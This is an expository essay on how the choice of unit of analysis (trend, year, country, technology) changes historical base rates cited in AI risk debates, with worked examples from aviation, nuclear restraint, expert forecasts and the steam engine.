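# The Unit-of-Analysis Problem in Historical Base Rates for AI Arguments

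## What a historical base rate is, and why the unit matters

A historical base rate is the share of past cases in which a stated outcome occurred. People use base rates to forecast. If 30% of similar projects failed, then 30% is a reasonable first guess at the next project's chance of failure. Arguments about artificial intelligence often use base rates because the events in dispute have not happened yet and the record of earlier technologies is the nearest thing to evidence. Every base rate depends on what counts as one case, which may be a science, an engineering field, a technology, an invention, a trend or a year. The unit-of-analysis problem is that the same stretch of history can give very different rates depending on this choice.

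Take the argument that AI progress could jump suddenly because other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, went through 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the power of explosives, looking for discontinuities. A discontinuity is a jump in a technological measure far ahead of its past trend, sized in years of earlier progress, and the group called one large if it was worth more than a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that 32% of the trends contained at least one large and clear discontinuity. She also reported that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and that the average trend had 0.001 of them per year. So a person who expects AI to leap can say that about a third of technological trends have done it, while a person who doesn't can use the yearly figure and put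 the chance of a leap in the next ten years at about 1%. Neither has misread the data. The figures are even compatible, since a constant chance of 0.1% a year adds up to about 26% over three centuries. (The 32% is probably too high for technology in general. The group went looking for trends with jumps in them, and Grace treats the figure as an upper bound at best.)

### The basic terms

Air safety is a good small example because its records are so complete. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025 and 54 among 37.9 million in 2024 (IATA, 2026). The share of cases that had an accident depends on whether a case is a flight or a year.

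| Unit | Cases | Cases with an accident | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flight (2025) | 38.7 million | 51 | 0.00013%, or one in about 760,000 |
| An airline belonging to IATA (2025) | more than 370 | at most about 21 | under 6% |
| A year (2024 and 2025) | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The middle row is an upper bound calculated from the published rates. Member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights, other airlines 3.09 and all airlines together 1.32, which implies that members flew about three quarters of the flights and had about 21 of the accidents. The share of airlines with an accident is below this bound if any airline had more than one.

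The first column gives the *unit*, short for unit of analysis, which is the kind of thing that counts as one case. Its *grain* is how coarse or fine it is. A year of world aviation is coarse and a single flight is fine. For an outcome of the form "at least one accident", coarse units give high rates. If a coarse unit contains n fine ones, each with an independent chance p of an accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year at the worldwide rate has about a 12% chance of an accident in that year. With 38.7 million flights, an accident is virtually certain. If the outcome is "no accident at all", coarse units give low rates instead. Almost every flight qualifies, but neither year does.

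The *outcome* needs as exact a definition as the unit. IATA counts structural damage as an accident only if the aircraft is written off or repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of the hull reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder mishaps now count as accidents and the rate is higher than it would be under a constant standard. Narrowing the outcome can also change the answer even when the unit is as coarse as a year. Every year has accidents, but 2025 had none in which the crew lost control in flight.

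The *sampling frame* is the list from which past cases are drawn. IATA takes its flight counts mainly from OAG, an aviation data company, and leaves out test flights, military flights and executive jets. Historians of technology rarely have a list this good. A list of famous inventions, for instance, omits most failures, which can cause survivorship bias, the error of counting only cases that passed a filter related to the outcome.

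A passenger estimating the risk of tomorrow's flight assigns it to a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose base rate the passenger applies to the new case. That rate can then serve as a *prior*, the probability one holds before considering evidence specific to the new case, such as a storm over the runway.

The last term is *trial*, which is what a probability model treats as one opportunity for the outcome to occur. In aviation, the flight can be both unit and trial. Someone who takes ten flights a year has ten trials, and about a one in 76,000 chance that year of being on a flight that has an accident. For technology, the trial is much harder to define. A trend might have a chance to jump every year, every time somebody sets a new record, or every time a team tries a new design. The record of past jumps doesn't settle which of these to use, and we can't calculate a probability without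 choosing one.

### Where the outside view comes from

Taking the *outside view* means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, divides a forecaster's information into two kinds. Singular information describes the case itself, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

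Kahneman and Tversky's main example was planning. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather is good. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, just as an accident is unlikely on any one flight but the world's airlines have one every year. If ten independent problems each have a 7% chance of happening, a delay is slightly more likely than not. Planners who go through the parts of their own project tend to miss this. In what Kahneman and Tversky then called an "external approach", planners instead look at how long similar projects usually take.

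Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to keep using the singular information. In their procedure, the forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward the expert's intuitive estimate, but only as far as the expert's accuracy warrants. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of this kind.

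Kahneman's favourite illustration was a failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, as he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked the members to write down how long a finished draft would take. *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces an earlier telling by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which dates the project to 1976 and says the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known all this for years, yet his own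 estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the textbook never reached a classroom.

The story is weak evidence for the outside view, though it is often told as a triumph. Kahneman himself attributes the forecast's accuracy to a fluke, and the sampling frame was one man's memory. The story is a good example of a question with a fixed unit, in which one case was one team, starting from nothing, at a comparable stage of the work. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer provide better evidence that the method helps in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. They studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies the decision maker happened to know.

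The method works when the past cases resemble one another and the new case resembles them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares this in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to drawing balls from one barrel. He cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they had said they usually did when asked about earlier work. The next essay resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other, so they are an excellent guide. Yudkowsky denies that self-improving AI resembles the invention of farming or the industrial revolution in this way. The economist Robin Hanson, who had extrapolated from those two cases, answered that his case had never rested on that one projection, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum.

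Both positions have some merit, and the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* puts them on a single scale. Coin tosses are at one end. Car accidents come next, where an insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past data it uses, followed by political events. Human extinction caused by AI is at the far end and, according to the essay, has no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that some problems were "essentially unique", such as predicting when leukemia would be cured. But they noticed that uniqueness depends partly on how the question is asked. For example, the costs of two development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare, but it is easy to compare the percentages by which they went over budget.

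### The reference class problem and the unit problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and the classes have different base rates. This is the reference class problem. A single flight, for example, can be classed by type of aircraft or by where the airline is registered. In 2025 IATA recorded 1.03 accidents per million flights for jets and 4.08 for turboprops, and 0.16 for airlines registered in North Asia and 7.86 for those registered in Africa. Narrowing the class to fit the flight more closely doesn't solve the problem, because the rates for small classes are erratic. The rate for turboprops registered in the Commonwealth of Independent States rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million in 2025 because of four accidents. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that different ways of using reference classes give priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for human extinction caused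 by artificial general intelligence by 2070. Forecasters have rules of thumb for choosing a class, but none makes the choice automatic.

The unit problem, deciding what counts as one case, is separate from the reference class problem, deciding which past cases are similar to the new one. In the table above, the flight and year rows both describe the world's commercial aviation, yet their rates are 0.00013% and 100%. The three figures from AI Impacts likewise come from one set of trends. Two people could agree that AI is a technological trend like any other, accept the same lists of trends and jumps, and still quote numbers that differ by a factor of 300, because one counts trends and the other counts years. Further argument about what AI resembles would not resolve that difference.

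People often change the reference class and the unit at the same time without noticing. The forecasting lesson *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) asks, as of November 2021, whether Joe Biden would still be US president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five terms that ended sooner than that gives 49 of 53, or 92%. This changes the class but keeps the unit, a presidential term. The lesson then uses the death rate for a man of Biden's age, about 5.1% a year, which gives him an 85% chance of surviving the term. Now the class is men of his age and the unit is a year of life. The 84% ignores his age and the 85% ignores assassination and resignation, so their agreement is mostly luck rather than confirmation.

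With technologies, even one event can count more than once. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke the trends for the speed of both passengers and military payloads, so it is one event but two discontinuities. Defining more trends of this sort, such as the speed of mail, can raise the total. Grace therefore prefers to count events when she gives an absolute number (ten, for large and clear discontinuities) and to give discontinuities as a fraction of the trends examined.

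The same ambiguity runs through six kinds of argument about AI:

- Sudden progress: technologies have often, or seldom, leapt ahead of trend, where a case may be a trend, a data point or a year.
- Timelines: research has typically taken so long to reach its goal, where a case may be a whole field, one project or a year of work.
- Theory before practice: people built working machines before they understood them, or after, where a case may be a science or a single device.
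- Safety of past technologies: feared inventions proved harmless, where a case may be a technology, one product or one year of use.
- Restraint: societies have, or have not, held back a technology they could have built, where a case may be a technology, a country or a decision.
- Speed of adoption: new technologies took decades to spread, where a case may be a technology, an industry or a firm.

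## Stating the claim, and what a counterexample can refute

All six arguments rest on claims about the past, which come in three forms. A *universal* claim covers every case, as in "nobody has ever stopped a technology." An *existential* claim is that something has happened at least once, as in "a government has given up a weapon it could have built." A *frequency* claim is about how often something happens, as in "feared technologies usually prove harmless."

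One counterexample refutes a universal claim, however many cases support it. An existential claim needs only one example, and no single case can refute it, since an opponent would have to go through every case and find nothing. A frequency claim barely moves either way. If 90 out of 100 feared technologies proved harmless, adding one that did harm lowers the share from 90% to 89%. (One case matters more in a small sample, where three out of three becomes three out of four.)

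In conversation, people switch from one form of the claim to another. "You can't stop technology" sounds universal, but a speaker who is given a counterexample will often reply that of course there are exceptions. The claim is now about frequency, and it may well be true, but the speaker needs a count of cases to support it.

### How grain changes a universal claim

Suppose experts' forecasts about technology are right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. We examine 20 units and ask whether every one contains a failed forecast.

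| Unit | Forecasts per unit | Chance that a given unit contains a failure | Chance that all 20 units do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast | 1 | 5% | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| A research field | 50 | 92% | 20% |
| A science | 200 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The experts are equally good in all three rows, but "every unit contains a failure" gets easier to satisfy as the units get coarser. A critic can say that every science contains an embarrassing failure, but not that every single forecast failed.

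Coarser units make the opposite claim, "no unit contains a failure", easier to refute, but only because they make a counterexample quicker to find. A single failed forecast anywhere in the record makes the claim false however we divide the record, because the failure always falls into some unit.

Both results depend on the word "contains". If the outcome requires the *whole* unit to fail, coarse units make it rarer. Nuclear weapons are an example. In *Paths Untaken*, a Verfassungsblog essay, Matthijs Maas (2022) counts about 31 to 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Ten countries are known or believed to have built a bomb, which leaves 21 to 28 programmes, or roughly 70%, that never produced one. Restraint is therefore the usual outcome if the unit is a national programme, but if the unit is the technology, there is only one case,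 and restraint failed in it. The count of programmes does include some that never got beyond discussion.

### Rescuing a claim by changing the unit

Changing the unit of analysis makes it easy to save a universal claim from a counterexample. Suppose one person says that nobody has ever stopped a technology, and another points out that Italy banned nuclear power. The first replies that France went on building reactors, so nuclear power wasn't really stopped. Italy's ban is a counterexample if the unit is one country's decision, but not if the unit is a technology worldwide.

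The reply may be fair, since the speaker may have meant the whole world all along. One test is to apply the new unit to the speaker's own evidence. If the speaker had listed the American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese bombs as five cases of countries that failed to hold back, they now count as one case. People who argue that restraint is common can make the same mistake in reverse, by counting Italy and Germany as two cases of restraint and the spread of reactors everywhere else as a single case of its absence.

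It also helps to ask what the speaker would now accept as a counterexample. Maas describes how people often respond to cases in which a state gave up a promising weapon. They say that the technology was probably never viable, and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. Sometimes that is correct, but a person who says it about every abandoned technology makes the claim impossible to refute, because they treat giving up a technology as proof that it wasn't worth having. Better evidence is what people believed before they knew how things would turn out.

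Sometimes a claim had the narrower meaning from the start. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), one commenter listed Mortimer Taube, an information scientist who denied in 1960 that machines could play chess, among the experts proved wrong by events. Another reread Taube's text and argued that he had meant playing with something like a human player's experience of the board, so a program that merely picks good moves doesn't refute him. The first commenter then marked the example as apparently mistaken.

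Before anyone answered him, Yudkowsky specified that he wanted cases where scientists wrongly declared a technology impossible even though the evidence of their day supported them. He ruled out any prediction that had stood for more than about seventy years. People still disagreed about what counted. One commenter offered the theory that a crystal one atom thick couldn't exist, which seemed to fail when physicists isolated graphene in 2004. Another answered that a free sheet of graphene does curl up, so the theory was right, and the mistake was forgetting that the sheet could be put on a backing. Whether this counts as a failed forecast depends on whether the case is the theory or the conclusion people drew from it.

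### Has anyone ever stopped a technology?

If the claim that nobody has ever stopped a technology is true, proposals to halt or slow AI look hopeless. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the idea that technology follows an inevitable path. She points out that people never pursue most of the machines they could build, and she lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work and later prohibited certain experiments. Human cloning has made little progress anywhere, even though countries have no explicit agreement to avoid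 it.

Most of these are cases of slowing rather than stopping. The strep A ban ended after about thirty years, and the DNA moratorium gave way to guidelines. They therefore refute the claim that nobody can slow a valuable technology, which Grace was mainly arguing against, but do little to refute the claim that nobody can stop one. Cloning is a better counterexample to that second claim, if we count a halt of several decades as stopping.

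AI Impacts, the group behind the study of discontinuities, has looked for stronger cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on that actor. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three that the group has investigated: geoengineering (here, deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine).

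| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | What went on anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Published research, which grew more than 20-fold in two years once a journal editor broke the taboo |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Reactors in other countries |
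| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 | At least 60 trials between 1970 and 2018 |

The last column comes from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the three cases. None is a technology that everyone gave up for good. Geoengineering comes closest, but according to the essay it is unsurprising that nobody has deployed it yet, since it would work within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. The lack of experiments is harder to explain that way. The essay's largest uncertainty is who was tempted. Earlier covid vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps not to Pfizer or Moderna, since demand for vaccines wasn't changing fast enough for a month or two to matter to them. The temptation that somebody actually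 resisted could have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

The unit problem appears in the group's longer list of possible cases, which the group hasn't investigated. The list includes genetically modified crops "in some countries", fracking "in some countries", and various weapons in some countries "and at some times". All of these are counterexamples if the unit is a country in a given period, but few are if the unit is a technology.

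Maas counts about 160 candidate cases in his wider survey, many of which need further analysis. Some don't involve restraint in any ordinary sense. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was invented in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Other cases have rival explanations. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for petrol engines, which buyers saw as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. The weapons cases are more persuasive. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, or "death dust", and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Every country that could have built these weapons declined to, so they count as stopped even when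 the unit is the whole world. A sceptic can still say that such weapons were useless, which may be true of a bomb as large as Teller's.

Treaties produce a similar split. A ban on biological weapons can hold in nearly every country and still fail as a ban on the technology, because a single violator is enough. The Soviet Union, for example, violated the ban and researched such weapons in secret.

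AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading. This method can show that people have resisted a tempting technology at least once, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many times they gave in. Maas adds that we tend to forget weapons that nobody built, so a casual reading of history makes restraint seem rarer than it was.

The right unit depends on the argument about AI. If the worry is that someone else will build a dangerous system whenever one country refuses, the unit has to be the whole world, and Italy's ban provides almost no evidence. AI Impacts makes the related point that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, so a country that builds none removes its share of the danger, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody. But if the claim is that competition makes it impossible for any one country to hold back, Italy's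 ban refutes it. Still, Maas doesn't expect restraint to come easily with AI. Past projects that one country dropped on its own often were far from completion with no profitable uses in the meantime, were run by a single institution, or faced a hostile public, and he considers these features absent or weaker in AI.

A recent case shows how narrow a claim a counterexample may refute. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months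 apart.

This refutes the claim that no leading AI company will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety unless forced to, but little else. The word "paused" in the headline about the announcement refers to one training run, and research at the company continued. This is consistent with Amodei (2026), who in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". The training run started at least six weeks late, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly too low. Citing the episode as proof that AI can be stopped changes the unit of analysis twice, from a training run to a company and from a company to the world.

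### Do the less intelligent ever control the more intelligent?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that people should therefore not count on controlling AI. His wording varies. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports a conference talk in which he described a mother controlled by her baby as "the only model we have" of such an arrangement, which makes the claim universal with one exception. In an interview that *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes, he asked how many examples there were of a much smarter thing being controlled by a much less smart one, and the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero". That answer allows no exceptions, so Hinton's example of the mother and baby refutes it.

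How rare the exception is depends on what we count. If we count pairs of individuals, exceptions are common. Women give birth to about 130 million babies a year, most people have been on both sides of some relationship in which the less capable party got its way, and managers direct employees who are cleverer than they are. If we instead count kinds of relationship, mothers and babies are one entry and managers and employees are another, so the list of exceptions is short, though longer than Hinton's.

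If the unit is a species, Hinton's rule loses its one exception, the mother and baby, because both are human. This makes the rule stricter but also leaves less evidence for it. In most familiar cases of one species controlling another, humans are the controlling species. Our power over cattle, dogs and chickens could count as three cases or as one case of human dominance, and one seems closer to the truth. The rabies virus is a possible counterexample, since it has no intelligence but can make a dog aggressive, which helps it spread through bites. Whether this is control depends on how the outcome is defined. The same is true of babies, since a baby can get its mother out of bed at night but has no say in where the family lives.

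The word "much" in the interview limits the claim to pairs with a large gap in intelligence. Those are the relevant pairs, because the AI systems that worry Hinton would be far more intelligent than people. This is a good reason for the word, even though it looks at first like a way to avoid counterexamples. It excludes the clever employees but not the baby.

Hinton uses his exception to argue that, since AI will be too capable to dominate, developers should give it something like a mother's concern for her child. For that he needs only the existential claim that a more capable being can look after a less capable one and respond to its demands, which his exception establishes. It doesn't follow that engineers can reproduce what evolution did. According to *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), Hinton still held in August 2026 that AI gets harder to control as it gets smarter. This is a fourth kind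 of claim, about a trend, and a list of examples and exceptions can't settle it. Settling it would require comparing how well people control systems of different ability.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

The most popular counterexamples in the AI debate are failed expert forecasts, used against the claim that we can safely ignore a technology if leading scientists call it impossible or remote. The philosopher Toby Ord (in his book *The Precipice*), Yudkowsky, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same small set. The researcher Michael Aird went through them in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, mostly using Ord's footnotes, and found each weaker than it looks, though not all of his commenters were convinced.

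In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". The next morning, as Ord tells it, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Rutherford's confidence had irritated Szilard into looking for a way, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds. Historians also dispute exactly when Szilard had the idea and how complete it was, and Rutherford may have been deliberately hiding a possible weapon. A commenter replied to Aird, who had raised these objections, that the first one supports Ord, because technology is even harder to predict if an expert's dismissal can bring about what it dismisses. Aird mostly conceded this, but still thought it mattered that Rutherford might have been hiding something, because a deliberate lie wouldn't count as a forecasting error.

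The second case is Enrico Fermi, who told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When somebody asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was also there, objected that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. By the end of 1942, Fermi was running the first nuclear reactor. Aird points out that things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have been well calibrated and unlucky. We would need his other forecasts to know. His success would count ten times as heavily against a forecaster who had said 1%, because the chain reaction was only a tenth as likely on that forecast.

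One commenter replied that a sound estimate is hardly better than a bad one if it leaves listeners with the wrong impression. If AI experts privately think 10% but say "remote" in public, people still can't tell what is coming. The commenter added that Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he produced one, so most of the information needed to predict it must have been missing. Aird agreed that such forecasts are hard but denied that this made Fermi's wrong. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2013 that Fermi's 10% estimate might have been justified. Every route to a bomb may have depended on the Earth still having a significant amount of the uranium isotope U-235, in which case nuclear weapons came close to being impossible.

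Wilbur Wright, the last of the three, is supposed to have predicted in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, two years before he and his brother Orville flew. The only evidence is his own speech to a French flying club in 1908. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story, embellished it in memory, or made the remark in frustration rather than as a forecast. Even if he did mean it, he said it once, in private, during years of work on the problem. A critic replied that this was speculation and that Aird had no evidence against the usual reading. That's true, but Wright's single recollection isn't much evidence for it either. Ord also mentions a long list of eminent scientists who called flight impossible. Aird looked up two quotations from a list of this kind, confirmed one, and for the other found only pages that repeated it without a source.

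Yudkowsky used a fourth case, atomic weapons, which most of the world first heard of when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Aird replied that the bomb was a secret wartime project, that several governments nevertheless knew such weapons were possible, and that AI research was far more open.

Another commenter objected that almost any twentieth-century forecast has some flaw, so anyone free to choose which flaws disqualify a forecast can always decide that the failures weren't serious forecasts. This is the same rescue by changing the unit, with "forecast" narrowed to "public, sincere, numerical forecast made under normal conditions". Aird, though, agreed with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded and wasn't defending the experts' record. He objected only that their cases supported those conclusions less clearly than the two implied.

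### Found by searching or drawn at random

Aird's more important objection is about how the cases got onto the list. To examine what four clear failures would show about how often experts are wrong, he compares two extreme hypotheses, that experts' forecasts about technology fail 1% of the time and that they fail 99% of the time. If we drew four forecasts at random, the probability that all four had failed would be 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸ on the first hypothesis and 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 on the second. Four failures would therefore favour the second by about 96 million to one.

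But nobody drew these cases at random. Ord and Yudkowsky probably went looking for failures, or remembered them from earlier searches. If 1% of 1,000 forecasts fail, there will be ten failures on average, and the chance of at least four is about 99%. If 99% fail, that chance is practically 100%. The evidence is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so someone who began with even odds between them should end up about 50.3% confident in the 99% failure rate.

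| How the four failures turned up | Probability if 1% of forecasts fail | Probability if 99% fail | Odds in favour of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random draws | 10⁻⁸ | 0.96 | about 96 million to 1 |
| A search through 1,000 forecasts | 0.99 | almost 1 | about 1.01 to 1 |
| A search through 100 forecasts | 0.018 | almost 1 | about 54 to 1 |

The last row isn't Aird's, but it shows that his argument depends on how many forecasts there were to search. With only 100, a 1% failure rate produces one failure on average, so finding four would be surprising. Hand-picked cases can be good evidence if there weren't many to pick from.

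Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' discontinuities project, made this point in a comment on the post. If there have been only about 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise. He thought both might make the top 20, which would raise the figure to 10%. (Among 10,000 patented inventions, the same two would be 0.02%.) Aird accepted the argument for the most important technologies, the ones Ord and Yudkowsky care about. But the percentage depends on who draws up the list and how finely it divides technologies, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way to judge importance.

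His count also makes it clear that the original four episodes involve only two technologies. Rutherford, Fermi and the surprise at Hiroshima all concern nuclear energy, and only Wright concerns flight. Someone who wants to know how often a *technology* surprises the experts therefore has two cases, cited by three authors who had probably been reading each other.

None of this weakens Ord's actual conclusion much. He wrote that confident denials by eminent scientists should make us sceptical of a technology but shouldn't lead us to bet our lives against it. When human survival is at stake, that holds even if such denials are wrong only 1% of the time. The cases refute the idea that an expert's denial settles the matter, but they can't show that experts are usually wrong.

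### The coffee argument

People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated have their own favourite cases. The writer Scott Alexander describes a common argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe. He parodies it by arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. He adds that the coffee story is itself wrong, because kings feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and people did meet in them to organize revolutions.

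Alexander considers whether the coffee story could support a better argument. Perhaps it is meant to remind us of the many panics over nothing, such as those about marijuana and violent video games. But people have also underestimated many dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. The argument would need to show that panics over nothing are more common than underestimated dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done this or could. The story also doesn't work as a small piece of evidence to add to others. If coffee had come up in an unbiased survey of past fears, we could learn a little from it. But an example chosen by someone looking for a false alarm shows only that there has been at least one, which everybody already knew.

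Alexander then admits that his own side does the same thing. He once liked Russell's use of the Rutherford story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Put unkindly, the argument is that people were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they may be wrong about another. He can't see why this is better than the argument about coffee. He concludes that such examples refute, at most, someone who is absolutely certain, and few people are.

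He is right that the two arguments have the same form, but people usually use the coffee story to support a stronger conclusion. Russell's conclusion, at least as Alexander first understood it, is only that a confident denial can be mistaken, and one example is enough to show that. One example would also be enough to show that a widespread fear can be mistaken. But the person who brings up coffee generally wants to conclude that AI *will* be safe, which would require nearly all feared technologies to have proved harmless. A longer list of harmless technologies wouldn't establish that either, unless whoever compiled it had looked just as hard for harmful ones. The Rutherford story fails in the same way when anyone uses it to argue that superintelligent AI is likely.

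## Choosing the unit: a science, a field, a technology or an invention

Anyone who wants to replace a favourite example with a count has to decide where one case ends and the next begins. Flights are easy to count because each has a takeoff and a landing. The steam engine is harder, because it could be one case or dozens, and it could begin in 1698 or in 1769.

One dispute about AI depends on this choice. Some researchers want a science of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, before anyone builds very powerful AI. Others expect to learn by trial and error, as they believe engineers usually have. Both sides use history to argue about whether working technology needs theory first, and they often cite the same machines.

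In 2017 the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared his field to alchemy in an award speech, saying that its tricks worked but nobody understood them well. The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun called this insulting and wrong in *Yann Response*. He wrote that engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave five examples: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he didn't think the problem was a lack of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that researchers could explain their insights to one another.

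LeCun's examples each compare a single machine with a whole science. A first machine is crude and early, while a science takes generations to mature, so such comparisons will nearly always show practice preceding theory. Choosing different units reverses the order in some of his examples. Euclid wrote about optics about nineteen centuries before anyone built a telescope, and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before engineers had built an electronic one. In cryptography, the order depends on the unit chosen. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. People used ciphers for thousands of years without a theory, but the public-key methods that now protect web traffic grew out of Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper.

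Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, objected to LeCun's comparison, saying that engineers of the telescope and the steam engine were building on natural science. He and LeCun could both be right, since a machine can come before the science that explains it and still build on a good deal of other science.

### Which engine, and which theory?

The steam engine is the favourite example of practice coming before theory. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* calls the laws of thermodynamics perhaps the best illustration of knowledge flowing "uphill", from tinkering to theory. Whether the example holds depends on what we count as the engine and as the theory.

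Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen's engine followed in 1712. In Newcomen's design, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the vacuum. In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow's university, thought of condensing the steam in a separate chamber so the cylinder could stay hot. On the theoretical side, the chemist Joseph Black measured the heat needed to make steam in 1764, Sadi Carnot analysed the efficiency of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius developed the modern form of thermodynamics from 1850.

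| What counts as the engine | What counts as the theory | Which came first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savery's pump (1698) | Carnot's analysis (1824) | Engine | 126 years |
| Newcomen's engine (1712) | Clausius's thermodynamics (1850) | Engine | 138 years |
| Newcomen's engine (1712) | Experiments on air pressure (from 1643) | Theory | 69 years |
| Watt's condenser (1765) | Clausius's thermodynamics (1850) | Engine | 85 years |
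| Watt's condenser (1765) | Black's measurement (1764) | Theory | 1 year |

The third row matters because it concerns an early engine, Newcomen's, which ran on atmospheric pressure. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), a history of the invention, credits the study of pressure with making the engine possible.

With broader units, the order disappears. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* dates the invention of the steam engine from the mid-1600s to just after 1850, and thermodynamics from just before 1700 to some time after 1850. The two periods overlap for about 150 years, so neither came first in any useful sense.

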